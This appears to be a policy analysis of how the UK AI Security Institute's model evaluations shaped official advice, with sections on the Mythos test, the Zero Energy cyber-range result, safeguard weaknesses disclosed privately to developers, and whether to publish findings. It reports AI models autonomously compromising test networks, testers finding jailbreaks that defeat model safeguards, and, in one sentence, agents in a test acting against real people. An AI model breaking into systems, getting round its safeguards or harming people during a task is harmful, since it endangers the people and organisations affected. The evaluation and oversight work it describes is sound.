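| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK government scan of its own code | Documented, with other causes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US turn towards testing before release | Unsupported; officials cited Mythos itself |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Official call for organisations to respond | Documented |
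| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Organisations fix flaws faster | Unsupported so far |
| Safeguard weaknesses reported privately | Developers fix them before release | Documented in general, but not counted |
| Safeguard weaknesses reported privately | Fewer people misuse models | Unsupported |
| US assessments of Chinese models | Members of Congress cite them | Documented |
| US assessments of Chinese models | Federal purchasing decisions | Plausible |
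| US assessments of Chinese models | Bans | Unsupported |

### Mythos: AISI's test or Anthropic's announcement?

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, saying the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. It kept the model from the public and let selected technology companies use it to find and fix flaws. Mythos was already famous by the time AISI published its evaluation, which came the week after the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

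AISI found in its evaluation that Mythos could exploit weakly protected systems, so it urged organisations to install updates regularly, control access, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs.

Some official advice came too early for the Mythos test to have caused it. On March 30, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, published a joint post on how defenders could use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents that post as a counterpart to its recent research on AI agents in realistic attacks. AISI's testing therefore already contributed to official advice before Anthropic's announcement.

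Other advice drew more on Anthropic's claims. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* cites the company for the claim that Mythos can turn unknown flaws into working attacks. In Britain, NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to expect patches addressing decades of technical debt, or old problems left unfixed. AISI had mainly tested Mythos on security puzzles and simulated networks, and had not counted old flaws in real software. The warning about patches therefore fits Anthropic's claims better than AISI's results.

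AISI also seems to have had little to do with the American turn towards testing models before release. Goldman attributes it to the administration's concern about Mythos and does not mention the British evaluation. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that "Mythos is the first" model of its kind and that the government had to build a system for those that followed. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of its own, so officials in Washington did not need a British test to learn what models could do. AISI's result may have persuaded some officials privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

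Anthropic's announcement probably accounts for most of the reaction to Mythos, but the company had an interest in making its model sound powerful, and Epoch AI describes sceptics who thought it was exaggerating. The law firm Stephenson Harwood concluded that AISI had confirmed some of the substance of Anthropic's claims and supported a position between hype and dismissal. This independent check was useful even if no particular decision depended on it. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, described an intense response, including concern about banks. It also pointed to similar systems from OpenAI and a Chinese company, so Mythos was not the only reason for concern.

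The British government's scan of its own code is the clearest practical result. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government paper, cites AISI's evaluations as evidence that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks. Over a month, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search public code for flaws, with help from AISI and the NCSC. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. The cost excludes staff time, and the teams already knew about some of the problems.

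The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. One flaw would have let an outsider run code on an automated government system by posting a specially written comment. The government also credits the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, so the result isn't due to AISI alone. But AISI's specialists took part, and the teams confirmed an AISI research finding that, with a well-designed process, many models slightly behind the frontier scan code about as well as the best ones. Departments can use that finding to save money.

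### Zero Energy and the call to respond

The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy. On December 1, 2026, the day AISI published the result, the NCSC issued a public warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It asked them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, replace old ones they can't patch or monitor, and install patches within hours.

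But the agency had already been issuing warnings for a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents on November 3. Officials based that warning on the surge in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing. NCSC's *Cyber chief* called for urgent investment in resilience and predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

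In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November 24, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Real attacks are at least as good a reason to act as a simulated one, and the NCSC acknowledged that its December advice was not new, so it would probably have issued a similar warning that winter without Zero Energy.

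Zero Energy did add evidence that the November attacks could not provide. In AISI's test, the models broke into a network that followed many good security practices and had no planted flaw. The November attackers had exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that, according to the NCSC, gave them no new capability. This made the December warning harder to dismiss than the November one, which an organisation with basic protections in place could reasonably have ignored.

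KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar cyber ability during 2027, based on other AISI research suggesting that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so that lag alone would put the date between January and March 2027. The NCSC's looser estimate is sensible because AISI has warned that the gap might widen.

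It is too early to know whether organisations have patched faster, since the NCSC made its call only four days before December 5.

### Fixes made in private

AISI has its most direct influence on models through findings it doesn't publish. When its testers get past a developer's safeguards, they can tell the company how they did it before the model is released. In a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government said AISI was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, but it did not give the number of fixes.

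The official figures measure the strength of model safeguards rather than changes in policy or public understanding. The press release highlights a roughly 40-fold rise in the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, but this compares just two models. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's reports, because developers also run their own tests and hire private testers.

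OpenAI says that internal and external testers looked for jailbreaks in Astra, and that it fixed the weaknesses they found. It then reran the attacks to check that they no longer worked. This is good evidence that developers act on what testers tell them. But OpenAI describes the internal and external testing together, so outsiders can't tell which fixes resulted from government testing.

Nor is it clear how much misuse these fixes prevent. Someone whose jailbreak stops working may find another or switch to an open-weight model.

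Private fixes support the case for government testing more than the case for publication, because a company can fix a weakness without the public knowing about it. A developer that expects AISI to publish later may plausibly work harder to fix its model first, but nobody has measured this effect.

### Chinese models and federal purchasing

American assessments of Chinese models have had some political effect, since Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna both raised them with the administration.

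The best evidence for an effect on purchasing is the centre's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the agreement supports AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. This could lead officials to reject a model because of a test result. But NIST's list of the centre's work, which includes assessments of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, doesn't link any of that work to a rejected purchase or a ban.

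The timing also counts against the evaluations having a strong effect on bans. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, about eight months before the centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The governor's stated concern was that Chinese apps would collect data, and a better score on a hijacking test would not address that. For a purchasing rule to show that the evaluations matter, it would have to cite a measured weakness and allow the model back once its developer had fixed it.

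### Which caveats reached readers

AISI warned in both the introduction to its Zero Energy announcement and the abstract of its technical report that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results did not reflect public use. Two other caveats mattered nearly as much: nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more access than AISI intended.

Few of these caveats reached the top of the news coverage. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) answered "Yes, in a test setting" and gave all three in its opening paragraph. Constantin mentioned the safeguards in the summary under the headline, and the setup error further down. Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) had no caveat in its headline or summary. Neither did Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci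 budowali je miesiącami* (2026), Polish for "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". Someone who read only that headline might think ChatGPT had broken into a real British system.

| Article | Headline shows it was a test | Caveats in the standfirst or opening |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis9 | Yes | Safeguards off; no defenders; setup error |
| Constantin | Yes | Safeguards off |
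| Zorz | Yes, as a "cyber range" | None |
| Kovacs | Yes | None |
| Benchmark.pl | No | None |

The "5 hours" in both the Polish headline and Constantin's was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run out of 12. The median run took about three times as long. The figure is accurate, but the headlines presented it as typical.

Zorz gave the fullest list of limits, though only after describing what the models had done. Besides the three main caveats, the list included Windows protections that AISI had turned off, software patches from before September 2026, and the narrow goal of recovering one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). AISI also had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker. KBY Technologies gave the limits a separate section and added AISI's warning that its findings were "a floor, not a ceiling". Readers can easily miss that warning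 because most expect caveats to make a result less alarming.

Caveats in published findings can also mislead readers. After the Mythos test in April, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the model's success and listed the lack of defenders among its key points. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* used the same evaluation to cast doubt on Anthropic, stressing that AISI could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Both articles were fair to the evidence, but a reader of Quinn's might have concluded that good defences would stop such models, which AISI had not yet tested.

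### What the Trends Report is for

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was meant to give the public a steadier picture than news about single models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's purposes as strengthening transparency, improving public understanding and shaping responsible debate. Officials planned to use the report to inform policy and guide their work with developers. A more promotional aim was to give the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI development.

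In the press release, the government wrote that the report was not intended to make policy recommendations and was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world AI risks today. This restraint protects AISI from the charge that it is campaigning for regulation, but it also makes the report's influence hard to trace, because a minister can cite the same findings in support of almost any policy.

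Some press coverage stayed very close to the government's version. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* repeated most of the main figures and quoted the AI minister and AISI's chief technology officer, but no outside expert. It kept the point about policy recommendations and left out the warning about real-world risk. The headline matched the government's emphasis on better safeguards, though the same findings could also have supported a headline about AISI defeating the safeguards of every system it tested.

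The press release said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, agents in an AISI test acted against real people. The statement may well have been true when officials wrote it, but regular reports need to state clearly when a newer finding overturns an older one.

### Publish the result or protect the test?

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders can't check a result they can't see. AISI's report on Zero Energy disclosed the faulty router and the missing defenders, so outsiders could allow for them when judging GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts. They couldn't have done so if AISI had announced only the score.

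Publication also offers some protection against political misuse. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Goldman she feared the Trump administration wanted to use evaluations as a political tool. That would be harder if the evaluator published its methods and its results for every company's models.

Officials have good reasons for some secrecy, since published tests could end up in training data or help criminals. Companies might also stop sharing models with an institute that embarrasses them, though OpenAI did not in one recent case. AISI published its full report on Astra's supply-chain attacks on September 28, and by November 10 it was testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's next Astra model.

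An evaluator can often publish a conclusion without revealing the test, or delay publication until the danger has passed. By the time the government described one notable flaw from its code scan in some detail, departments had fixed every critical weakness. AISI could treat jailbreaks similarly, but it would need to wait longer, because a method that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model.

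Publishing findings may lead buyers to mistake a tested model for a safe product, a risk that secrecy advocates mention less often. Rob van der Veer, a security specialist, told Goldman that companies should design their systems as if the model could still fail. A published result should therefore state what the evaluator did not test.

A classified result can be very useful to officials, who can warn a power company or ask a developer to delay a release, but it can do much less for public trust. When the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable two models in June, the public saw the action but not the evidence. People who already trusted the administration could assume it had a good reason, while everyone else had no new evidence to change their minds.

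Someone with a security clearance who does not work for the evaluator could check classified tests. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament already examines secret material, and it could report whether a classified test supported the government's conclusion. The public would then have to trust the committee instead of the minister, which is a modest improvement. The government could also publish its verdict on whether the model had crossed the threshold, even if the evidence stayed secret. Later events could then prove the evaluator wrong, and if they didn't, people would have a reason to believe it.

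### What would show real influence

The strongest evidence would be a decision that changed because a government disagreed with a developer. Suppose a company rates its model below its cyber threshold, AISI finds that the model is above it, and the company delays the release, citing AISI's result. Anthropic's announcement can explain much of the reaction to Mythos, but it could not explain a delay like this. Draft policies from before and after a finding would also help, if the government later released them.

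AISI could publish yearly counts of the safeguard weaknesses it reported, how many developers already knew about, and how many they fixed before release. In a hypothetical year, if AISI reported 50 weaknesses, and developers already knew about 20 and fixed 24 of the other 30, AISI could reasonably take credit for 24 fixes. It could leave out how each attack worked to protect its methods.

The NCSC could run an experiment to measure the effect of a published finding. It would send 2,000 organisations the same advice to take old systems offline, and include a summary of the Zero Energy result in half of the messages, chosen at random. A month later, it would scan the internet to see which of those systems were still online. If 30% of the organisations that received the result had taken systems offline, compared with 25% of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once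 in 80 such experiments.

Researchers could test public understanding in the same way. They would show some people only the Polish headline and others the opening paragraph from Thesis9, then ask whether the model had broken into a real network, whether anyone was defending it, and whether an ordinary customer could do the same. If most people in both groups answered correctly, the missing caveats would matter less than they seem to. If the headline group answered wrongly, AISI would have good reason to put its main caveats in the title and first sentence of its announcements, where journalists are most likely to copy them.
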